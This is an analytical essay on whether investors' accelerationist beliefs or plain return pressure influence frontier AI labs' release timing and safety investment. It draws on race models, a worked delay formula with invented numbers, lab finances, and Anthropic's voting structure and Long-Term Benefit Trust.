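# Investor Ideology and Return Pressure in Frontier AI Labs' Release and Safety Decisions

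## The two kinds of investor pressure and how each could reach a lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two examples. Such labs spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and much of the money comes from venture capital firms, big technology companies and, since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, members of the public. Some of the best-known investors think the world should build AI as fast as possible and that slowing down does harm. If those investors have influence, they might lead a lab to release models sooner and spend less on making them safe. But investors with no opinion about AI also like early releases, because they want a return on their money, so a hurried release is weak evidence about anyone's beliefs.

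Suppose a lab has finished training a model and can either release it this month or test it for another month. Two investors call the chief executive to urge a release now. One runs a venture fund and thinks every month without better AI means more deaths. The other manages a pension fund and has no view on the future of AI, but has noticed that a competitor released a strong model last week. If the lab releases the model this month, an outsider who sees only the release date cannot tell which call influenced the decision, or whether either did, since the chief executive may have planned to release it then anyway.

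The venture investor's belief matters separately only if it leads to a request that profit alone would not. "Investor ideology" here means beliefs about how AI should develop, to the extent that they lead an investor to want something other than the highest return. An investor who sincerely believes that fast AI development is good for humanity, and also the best way to make money, may still give exactly the same advice as the pension manager.

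### What accelerationists believe

Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it is harmful. Its best-known statement by an investor is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", which is meant to sustain a spiral in which technology makes goods cheaper, cheaper goods free up spending, and the new spending pays for more technology.

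He argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. On this view, an extra month of testing leads to deaths, and anyone who proposes it needs a good reason.

Andreessen's argument is one-sided because he counts the people a delayed model would have saved but not those a badly tested model might hurt. Someone who shares all his hopes for medicine could still want the extra month of testing if the tests had a decent chance of catching a serious problem.

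He also lists ideas he regards as enemies, including "existential risk", the precautionary principle, "trust and safety" and "risk management". The last two are also names of departments in ordinary technology companies, so this passage bears most directly on safety spending. But he is writing about society's attitude to technology, and he doesn't say how long a company should test a model or how many safety staff it should employ.

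The manifesto also makes belief and profit harder to separate, because Andreessen thinks they go together. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, while society gets the other 98%. If that is right, a company pursuing profit creates about fifty times as much value for others as for itself. An investor who accepts this has little reason to distinguish between the two motives.

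The firm's later policy writing is milder. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) writes for a16z that "we should prioritize safety" and that existing laws already bind AI companies. He wants new rules to govern how people use AI, not its development. He thinks innovation should be legal by default and regulators should have to show why a restriction is necessary. Someone could hold these views and still hope that a lab would voluntarily test its models for as long as it takes. The firm has not withdrawn the older text, though, and on 1 January 2026 Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reposted their 2023 conversation about it as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

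The venture firm a16z prints a notice under its posts that the views are those of individual staff and not of the firm's investment adviser. Firms include such notices for legal reasons, but the distinction is fair. A venture firm mostly invests other people's money, and those people expect a return whatever the partners believe about humanity's future.

Three other venture firms, Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures and 8VC, often come up in discussions of accelerationist money, but it would be a mistake to treat all four as a bloc.

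Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Founders Fund, worries most about stagnation. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he argued that society takes too few technological risks. But he expects much less from AI than Andreessen does. He compared it to the internet of the late 1990s, important but well short of a total transformation.

Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures and an early backer of OpenAI, argues for speed mainly because of China. In his 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* he treated losing the race to China as a greater danger than an AI that turns on people. In March 2024 he and Andreessen argued publicly over whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download. Khosla compared this to publishing the Manhattan Project, while Andreessen defended open release. Each man's position also suited his portfolio, since OpenAI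 keeps its leading models closed and a16z had backed Mistral, a French developer of open models. Financial interest may therefore explain even those disagreements between investors that appear to be about principle.

Joe Lonsdale, who founded 8VC and earlier co-founded the data company Palantir, bases his arguments mostly on American industrial and military strength. It is hard to infer from those arguments whether a lab should test a model for one month or two.

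Andreessen Horowitz is also active in politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) promise to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who do not. These efforts are aimed at the law rather than at a lab's own choice of release date.

### Return pressure and its scale

Return pressure is the pressure any investor would put on a company to earn revenue and raise its value, whatever the investor's beliefs. It is now very strong at the leading labs.

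Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). News outlets disagree about the company's value at the end of that day. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) puts it at about $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. Both use a closing price of about $97 a share, so the valuations must be based on different share counts, roughly 18 billion and 13 billion.

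*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported from the company's filing that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Sales are still small relative to either valuation, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term purchases of computing power.

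Anthropic's future bills are larger. By November it had signed purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If sales stayed at the third-quarter rate, the company would take in $68 billion over four quarters, which would not cover these payments, let alone its other costs.

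Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If such a company delayed a new model by a month, it would lose the extra business the model would have won, plus any customers who moved to a competitor and stayed there. It would not lose a full month's sales, because its older models would still bring in revenue. The potential losses are reason enough to hurry, even if nobody involved holds a theory of technological progress.

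Some of this pressure comes from the lab's own management. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that Anthropic must order its computing power years ahead, when it can only guess at future sales. With too little, it would lose customers to competitors, and with too much, it could be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts. Once management has signed the contracts, though, the company owes the payments no matter who owns its shares.

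OpenAI's position is tighter. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In March 2026 it completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. An investor who had backed both labs said that buying into the round made sense only on the assumption of an IPO at $1.2 trillion or more, about 40% above that valuation (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors*).

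Since then growth has stalled. At the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, was about $50 billion, no higher than two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Sources attribute the shortfall largely to the disappointing debut of its GPT-6.2 model, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). If they are right, one weak release did much to stall sales growth at a trillion-dollar company. Executives might conclude that they should release the next model sooner, or that they should hold it until it is good.

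Public listing may increase the pressure further. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes a fortnight in June 2026 in which Anthropic published a call for a coordinated "slowdown or pause", released its most capable public model to date and filed confidentially for its IPO. The article says quarterly earnings reports push technology firms to put growth above everything else, but offers no evidence. It also presents the warnings and the launches as a contradiction, but a lab can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. The episode does show that a lab can release models fast while its leaders publicly reject accelerationism.

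### How an investor could change the decision

An investor's wishes can affect a lab's release and safety decisions only if they reach someone who makes those decisions. The five main channels do not convey ideological pressure and pressure for returns equally well.

Investors can influence a lab formally through control rights such as votes, board seats and vetoes, which are separate from a share of the profits. A director can question a release plan or vote to dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders with enough votes can choose the directors. Labs differ greatly in how much of this power they give investors, and a very large stake may come with very little control.

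Investors can also attach conditions to their money. For example, they may pay in instalments and hold back the next one until the company reaches a revenue target or launches a product. A condition like this could lead the company to shorten testing, even if its terms don't cover safety.

Investors can also threaten not to fund the next round. This threat requires no legal right and can go unspoken, because executives who will need money in six months can guess what investors want. Its strength depends on how easily the lab could replace the investor. OpenAI's March round had more than 25 investors and was oversubscribed, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, as The Next Web reported. Losing an accelerationist investor over a delayed model would have mattered little then. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December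 OpenAI was seeking at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion that it had sought in September, because investor interest had fallen short. A lab in that position has to listen more carefully to each remaining investor, whether the investor cares about returns or about faster AI development.

Advice and social ties are harder to observe because they leave the fewest records. Investors and founders talk on the phone, eat together and sit on the boards of each other's companies. This channel probably suits ideological pressure best, since an investor who persuades a chief executive that delay causes deaths doesn't need to threaten anything.

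Finally, investors choose which founders get funded. An accelerationist can fund founders who already want to move quickly, then never raise release dates with them. No lab changes its behaviour as a result, but if enough investors did this, the industry might move faster because cautious founders would never have got started.

### Two outcomes, and the problem of cause

Investors might affect a lab's release timing and its safety investment. Release timing is how long the lab waits between finishing a model and making it available, including delays and cancelled releases. Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and testing time that the lab gives to making its models safe. Either can change without the other. A lab could double its testing staff without changing its release date, or it could hold back a finished model for two months for commercial reasons while nobody tests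 it.

If labs with accelerationist investors released models sooner, that alone would not show that the investors caused it. Suppose runners who train with a particular strict coach finish marathons faster than other runners. The coach may make them faster, which would be a treatment effect. Or the coach may accept only people who are already fast, or fast people may seek out strict coaches, which would be a selection effect. Or the coach may be expensive, and people with money may also have more free time to train. Money would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both who hires the coach and who runs fast.

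A treatment effect is a change in the lab's behaviour that the investor caused. A selection effect arises when accelerationist investors pick labs that were already releasing quickly, or when impatient founders pick accelerationist investors. The most troublesome confounder is founder control, where founders can outvote investors or choose the directors. Such founders can decide both whose money to take and when to release. An impatient founder might take accelerationists' money and also release early, so the investors' beliefs would match the lab's conduct without having influenced it.

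The choice of comparison can also mislead. Any investor brings return pressure, so comparing a lab that has an accelerationist investor with a lab that has no outside investors would mix the two pressures together. Isolating the effect of belief would require comparing a lab that has an accelerationist investor with the same lab, at the same moment, under an investor who wants returns just as much but has no views about AI. Since that is impossible, researchers have to use another lab or another year as a stand-in, which will differ in other ways too.

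## Theory: what belief and profit each predict

Investors who care only about returns still want some safety. A model that gives bad advice or deletes a customer's files costs somebody money, and a lab that prevents such failures can charge for it. The amount of safety a pure profit-seeker would pay for is the baseline for judging whether accelerationist belief changes anything.

### Why safety can be profitable

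*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a lab that sells access to its AI to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The lab bears none of these losses, so it isn't obvious why it would spend anything on preventing them.

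The lab and the agencies care only about profit, and they act in four stages. First, the lab decides how much safety training to do. Second, it bargains with each agency over an access fee. Third, each agency decides whether to add safety training with its own data. Fourth, the agencies compete for travellers.

Safety training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. An agency's cost of serving one traveller is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost that more data cannot reduce, b is the accident cost at the baseline level of training, and β sets how quickly accidents fall as the data grows. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost. An agency's own data counts in full towards N, while the lab's data counts for less because it is less relevant to travel bookings, but it helps every agency.

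The lab recovers its spending through the fee, which divides the extra profit from using the chatbot between the lab and each agency. Suppose the chatbot saves an agency $100,000 a year after the lab's running costs, but accidents cost the agency $40,000. That leaves $60,000 to divide, and if the two sides bargain equally well, the lab gets $30,000. If better training halves the accidents, there is $80,000 to divide and the lab gets $40,000. Although the agencies pay for all the accidents, the lab earns an extra $500,000 a year from the improvement if it has 50 agencies as customers.

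With the same figures, the lab may still do too little. The training is worth $1 million a year to the lab and its customers combined, but the lab collects only half of that, so it would refuse to do the training if it cost $700,000 a year. The agencies would gain by jointly offering the lab more money, but each negotiates its own fee after the lab has made its choice. An investor interested only in returns would therefore turn down some safety work that is worth more to the lab and its customers than it costs.

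Competing agencies each invest more in safety than they would if they were trying to maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more trips, some of which it takes from its rivals. Those trips add to the agency's sales but not to the industry's. In Tsoy's formulas, with four agencies whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, an agency gains twice as much from cutting its own accident costs as the industry does. But new competitors also reduce each agency's sales, which leaves it less to gain from preventing accidents, so total safety investment can fall as they enter.

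Several assumptions limit what this implies for a frontier lab. In the model, all customers have the same costs, and none can use AI to drive the others out of business. The main analysis has only one lab. Tsoy argues in an appendix that more labs would lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged, but this requires that customers find it hard to switch, and many of Anthropic's business customers can leave at short notice. The model also has no release date, so safety training costs the lab money but never makes it lose its lead over a competitor.

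Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk, where the profit motive for caution looks much weaker. Suppose a lab wants another month to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A travel agency won't pay a higher fee for that test, so a profit-seeking investor would support it only if the lab itself stood to lose from a disaster, for instance through lawsuits, regulation or public anger. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes the lack of a similar race in the pharmaceutical industry mainly to such pressures, which make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Where these pressures are weak, an investor with no beliefs about AI and a convinced accelerationist may both oppose the extra month.

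### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a winner-take-all race to build AI. Each of n teams has a skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams draw their skill at random from the range 0 to μ, so when μ is large, skill affects who wins more than lowering safety does. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds.

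Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, because the rival's AI would also have worked with probability s. Against this, the team adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. It stops reducing safety when se/μ equals 1/n, which gives

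s = μ/(en),

or full safety if the result is above 1. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the safety level is 0.4 and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8. With only two teams, safety is complete even at full enmity.

Profit and belief can imply different levels of enmity (e) towards rival labs. An investor who expects the winner to take the whole market gets nothing from a rival's success, so e is 1. An accelerationist who wants humanity to have advanced AI, and doesn't mind who builds it, has an e close to 0, and teams run on that principle would choose full safety. This is partly because the model leaves out time, so no team in it can object to delay itself. But some accelerationists care very much who wins. Vinod Khosla fears that China will develop advanced AI first, which implies a high e towards Chinese labs. So we need to know why an accelerationist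 investor wants speed to predict what they will ask for.

The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one more month of delay must reduce catastrophe risk before a lab in a purely financial race would accept it. The risk is measured as cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period of development. If three labs decided together, a 0.25% reduction would make up for receiving their profits a month later. A lab deciding alone would require 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points again make up for the later profits, 0.50 arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership.

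Gan inferred the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, so the calculation can't show that money explains nearly all the hurry. It assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then sets the contest at whatever strength would produce that choice. The 7.5% is what remains after the other two causes are subtracted. If accelerationist investors supplied part of the hurry in real labs, this method would count their influence as commercial rivalry. The total also depends on the assumed danger. It is 8.3% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 1.7% if the chance is 25%.

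A profit motive does not always lead to a race, either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If their AI gets ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. They race when the risk is low, but when it is high they can hold themselves to the pace of safety research because each has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, so the same two firms with the same owners might race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when owners are patient and harder when firms can develop AI in secret, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival notices.

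Financial competition can make firms act in ways that look irrational. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that in a large enough market, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. If accelerationists tend to fund challengers rather than market leaders, the labs they back may hurry simply because they are behind.

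### A simple model of one release

These theories suggest that, for any finished AI model, some release delay would maximize the company's value. Preventing accidents makes that delay longer, and the advantage of being early makes it shorter. The following illustration, created for this reference with invented numbers, shows how the financially optimal delay might combine with the wishes of a founder and an ideological investor.

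Suppose the founder wants to delay release by f weeks, and the company's value is highest after a delay of v weeks. Investors have a weight w between 0 and 1 in the decision, and the founder has weight 1 − w. These weights measure influence, so w may be larger or smaller than the investors' share of the company. The lab will choose a delay of d weeks.

The founder's dissatisfaction is (k/2)(d − f)². The square means that a release date two weeks from the ideal is four times as bad as one that is one week away, and the curvature k sets how steeply the dissatisfaction grows. An investor who cares only about returns has a loss of (k/2)(d − v)². An ideological investor has the same financial loss and also dislikes each week of delay by an amount L, which adds Ld. The lab chooses the d that makes the weighted total as small as possible:

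(1 − w)(k/2)(d − f)² + w[(k/2)(d − v)² + Ld].

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to d is zero:

(1 − w)k(d − f) + wk(d − v) + wL = 0.

Dividing by k and solving for d gives

d = (1 − w)f + wv − wL/k.

L/k is how many weeks earlier than v the ideological investor would release if it alone decided.

For example, a founder might want 8 weeks of testing at a company whose value peaks at 3 weeks. Investors have a weight of 0.2, and L/k is 2 weeks. Without investor influence, the delay would be 8 weeks. Investors who want only returns would reduce it to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0 weeks, so return pressure removes 1.0 week. If they also dislike delay itself, that removes another 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 weeks, and the lab releases after 6.6 weeks.

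An outsider who sees a delay of 6.6 weeks cannot work backwards to these causes, because very different situations lead to the same date.

| Situation | f | v | w | L/k | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological investors with some influence | 8 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 6.6 |
| Founder who ignores investors | 6.6 | any | 0 | any | 6.6 |
| Less patient founder, investors who want only returns | 7.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
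| Stronger commercial reason to hurry, no ideology | 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| More powerful investors, no ideology | 8 | 3 | 0.28 | 0 | 6.6 |

The most awkward possibility is a founder who gives investors no weight in the final decision. Such a founder might have preferred 6.6 weeks all along, whoever the investors were. Or the investors might have persuaded the founder, over several years of conversation, to want 6.6 weeks instead of 8. Their belief would then have caused the whole change.

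Knowing how much power investors have does not distinguish the two motives either. If investors' weight doubles to 0.4, return pressure removes 2.0 weeks and ideology removes 0.8. Both effects double, so a finding that labs with powerful investors release sooner would fit either motive equally well.

### A prediction that separates belief from profit

A profit-seeker and an accelerationist are most likely to disagree when waiting would make the company more valuable.

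*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) sets out when that happens for a firm without competitors. The firm can release a product now, or test it for one period and release it only if it passes. Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion per period for two periods, and an unsafe one costs the firm $4 billion before the firm withdraws it. The test catches 80% of unsafe products.

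If the chance that the product is unsafe is 10%, releasing now earns $1.4 billion on average and testing first earns $0.82 billion, so the firm should release. If the chance is 30%, releasing now earns $0.2 billion and testing first earns $0.46 billion. Testing first becomes the better choice once the chance passes about 24%. The firm's own liability is enough reason to test, even if the firm has no concern for the public.

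An investor who counts delay as a harm in itself might still want to release at 30% if avoiding the delay is worth more to them than the $0.26 billion the firm would give up. Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths could justify that choice.

The delay formula gives the same result. Suppose testers discover that the new model sometimes deletes customers' files, and a 10-week delay to fix this would now maximize the company's value. The founder still prefers 8 weeks, and investors still have a weight of 0.2. Investors who want only returns would lengthen the delay from 8 weeks to 8.4 weeks (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10). A committed accelerationist, whose L/k is 10 weeks, would want to release at once and would shorten the delay to 6.4 weeks (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0).

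This separates profit-seekers only from strongly committed accelerationists. An investor supports another week of waiting until the delay reaches v − L/k. An investor with L/k of 2 weeks would personally choose a delay of 8 weeks here, and so would look much like a cautious financier. Someone with mild accelerationist beliefs disagrees with a profit-seeker only in the last few weeks before v, and detecting that would require good records.

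Evidence for the prediction would also have to show that waiting was profitable for the particular lab given what its rivals were doing, not just that all labs would have earned more by waiting together. Choi and colleagues find that when the first firm to release keeps a larger share of the market, competitors may all release early even though this lowers their combined profits. Competition can also delay releases, since a firm may wait to see whether its rival's product is safe. A rise in the lab's share price when it announces a delay would be one sign that waiting was profitable.

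Even then, an investor who pressed for release might have disagreed about the facts. Someone who thinks the tests rarely find anything important could wrongly expect an early release to make more money. That is a mistake about v and does not show a willingness to give up profit. A venture firm might also own several startups that need the new model for their products, so it could gain financially from an early release that lowered the lab's value. The clearest evidence of a willingness to give up profit would be an investor who accepted that waiting would be more profitable, had no such outside interest, and still asked the lab to release.

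### When belief raises the price

Investors' beliefs may affect the company's financial position, although the model has so far treated the two as independent. Investors who expect AI to transform the world soon will probably pay more for a share of a lab, and the lab then needs more revenue to justify the price. If growth disappoints, it may have to raise its next round at a lower valuation, and its employees' shares lose value. A delay therefore does more financial damage, which gives investors a stronger reason to oppose it, including those who bought at the higher price without sharing the beliefs behind it.

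The finance paper *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* describes a general version of this problem. It says a share price is too high when managers cannot deliver the performance needed to support it, and that the resulting pressures tend to destroy part of the company's value. Its examples include Enron and WorldCom, which both became notorious for false accounts. These cases illustrate how an inflated price can distort managers' decisions, but they are weak evidence that it would lead a lab to shorten its safety tests.

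Suppose that enthusiastic investors raise the lab's valuation, and the added pressure shortens the most profitable delay from 3 weeks to 2. With the other numbers as in the original example, the lab releases after 6.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 6.4 weeks, compared with 7.0 if nobody had held accelerationist beliefs. Of the 0.6-week difference, 0.4 comes from the investors' dislike of delay and 0.2 from the higher valuation. A researcher who compared only labs with equal valuations would find only the 0.4, because the rest of belief's influence acts through return pressure.

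A high valuation might instead give a lab more room to wait, because the lab can raise the same money by selling a smaller share, which leaves the founder with more control. If this reduced the investors' weight from 0.2 to 0.15 and v stayed at 3 weeks, the delay would be 6.95 weeks, almost as long as if the investors had no accelerationist beliefs. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

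Comparing labs with equal valuations can also mislead because the labs may differ in commercial strength. If accelerationists pay inflated prices, a lab without them needs a stronger business to reach the same valuation. A lab with loyal customers and plenty of revenue can more easily delay a release for another month of testing, so a statistical test would have to separate that advantage from the effect of having investors who accept delays.

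## Company documents: who has the power to decide at each lab

In the release model above, the investors' weight w scales both kinds of pressure. Company documents record the formal part of w, which is votes and contracts. They can't give its full value, because w also includes persuasion and worry about the next funding round. But charters, stock-market filings and agreements with regulators can show whether any investor could legally force a lab to release a model or stop it from doing so.

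Suppose Anthropic's management wants to test a finished model for another month, and a large investor wants it released next week. The investor might propose a shareholder resolution, try to replace the directors, rely on a clause in a contract, or sue.

### Anthropic's shares and votes

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company publishes before it sells shares to the public. The cover page lists five classes of stock.

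| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
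| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The "general vote" covers shareholder resolutions and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders can win it with their Class F share alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. The founders could therefore defeat a resolution demanding faster releases even if every outside shareholder supported it.

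The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. According to Lichtenberg, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion among the seven. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, so the founders' shares must come to about 10% of the company. Selling more stock to the public does not weaken the Class F share. The founders would keep it even if they gave away nearly all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

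Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than the founders do together. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. In October, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Amazon had capped its stake at 12%, which fits the later 14.6% figure only if the two documents count shares differently. According to the prospectus, both companies hold shares without a general vote, so neither percentage would help Amazon win a resolution.

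If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes, so the Class A holders, including outside shareholders, decide the matter. The Class F share also disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for a new shareholder to replace the whole board quickly.

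*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Cory Weinberg, The Information) described the plan as giving Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, to protect against outside shareholders. Until the IPO, venture investors had their own director. Venture firms usually buy preferred stock, and the holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). An earlier charter also required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters, which Anthropic listed in a confidential agreement. These lists usually cover mergers, new share issues and the like, but outsiders can't rule out that this one covered something closer to a release.

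Anthropic's IPO ended the investors' separate board seat, since the general vote now fills all three seats that the trust does not. A study of whether investors influenced a 2024 release has to use the charter in force that year, because the current one would understate the earlier investors' power.

### The trust, and who can overrule it

A board can dismiss the chief executive, so the power to choose most of its members matters more than the power to win resolutions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those four appointments requires additional approval.

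Investors don't vote on Anthropic's trustees. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but gives them no shares, according to Weinberg, so they don't lose money when a delay lowers the share price. Anthropic calls them "financially disinterested" and presents the trust as a way to keep the company's governance in line with its mission.

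The trust does not decide when a model comes out. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors and give advice, and Anthropic must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives the trust's directors a chance to object, according to loops. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed.

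The trust's appointees lost their majority on the board in May 2026, when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. By 7 October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so for at least four months Amodei and the other two directors from outside the trust could have outvoted all the trust's directors. There is no sign that they did, but a dataset that coded Anthropic as "controlled by an independent trust" for that summer would have been wrong in practice.

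*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), raises a different objection, which is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Of the four serving trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve, and one studies physics at Harvard. None of them made their name in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Their lack of a financial stake still protects them from investors. The more likely problem is that trustees who can't judge a model's dangers for themselves will rely on management, which gives the founders more influence than the seat count suggests.

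Critics have worried for longer about who could abolish the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a safeguard for stockholders that would let a large enough supermajority of them overrule the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Trustees might avoid decisions that stockholders oppose if stockholders could abolish the trust in response.

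AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that, under the charter of the time, changing the sections that protect the trust required both a set level of stockholder support and the votes of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had chosen three of the five, nobody could have changed those sections without the votes of at least two of the trust's directors. But a separate agreement governed the trust, and Anthropic had not published it. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that praised Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors held a "kill switch". In October 2026, loops read the revised charter, which contained no way for stockholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

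Anthropic attached the trust agreement and the founders' agreement to its S-1. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' role comes from Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a competitor lose the stock.

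Suppose the trust's directors insist on a two-month delay that the founders and most of the staff think is pointless. The founders and staff could override the trust and release the model. An outside investor who also wants the release can't start an override alone. Unless the founders are deadlocked, investors have less than half the votes, so they can't win a general vote by themselves either.

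The critics were right that people with a financial stake in Anthropic could undo its safety arrangements, but those people are now mainly insiders. Many employees have Anthropic stock as well as Class E votes, and a long delay could cost them a lot of money. This is ordinary return pressure, but it comes from employees instead of a venture fund. Employees might also side with the trust if they thought the founders were being reckless, and then the founders could not use this route.

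### Whether directors must put safety first

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors may accept lower profits to make a model safer, but they aren't required to put safety first, and they could decide that delaying a release by another month would cost the company too much.

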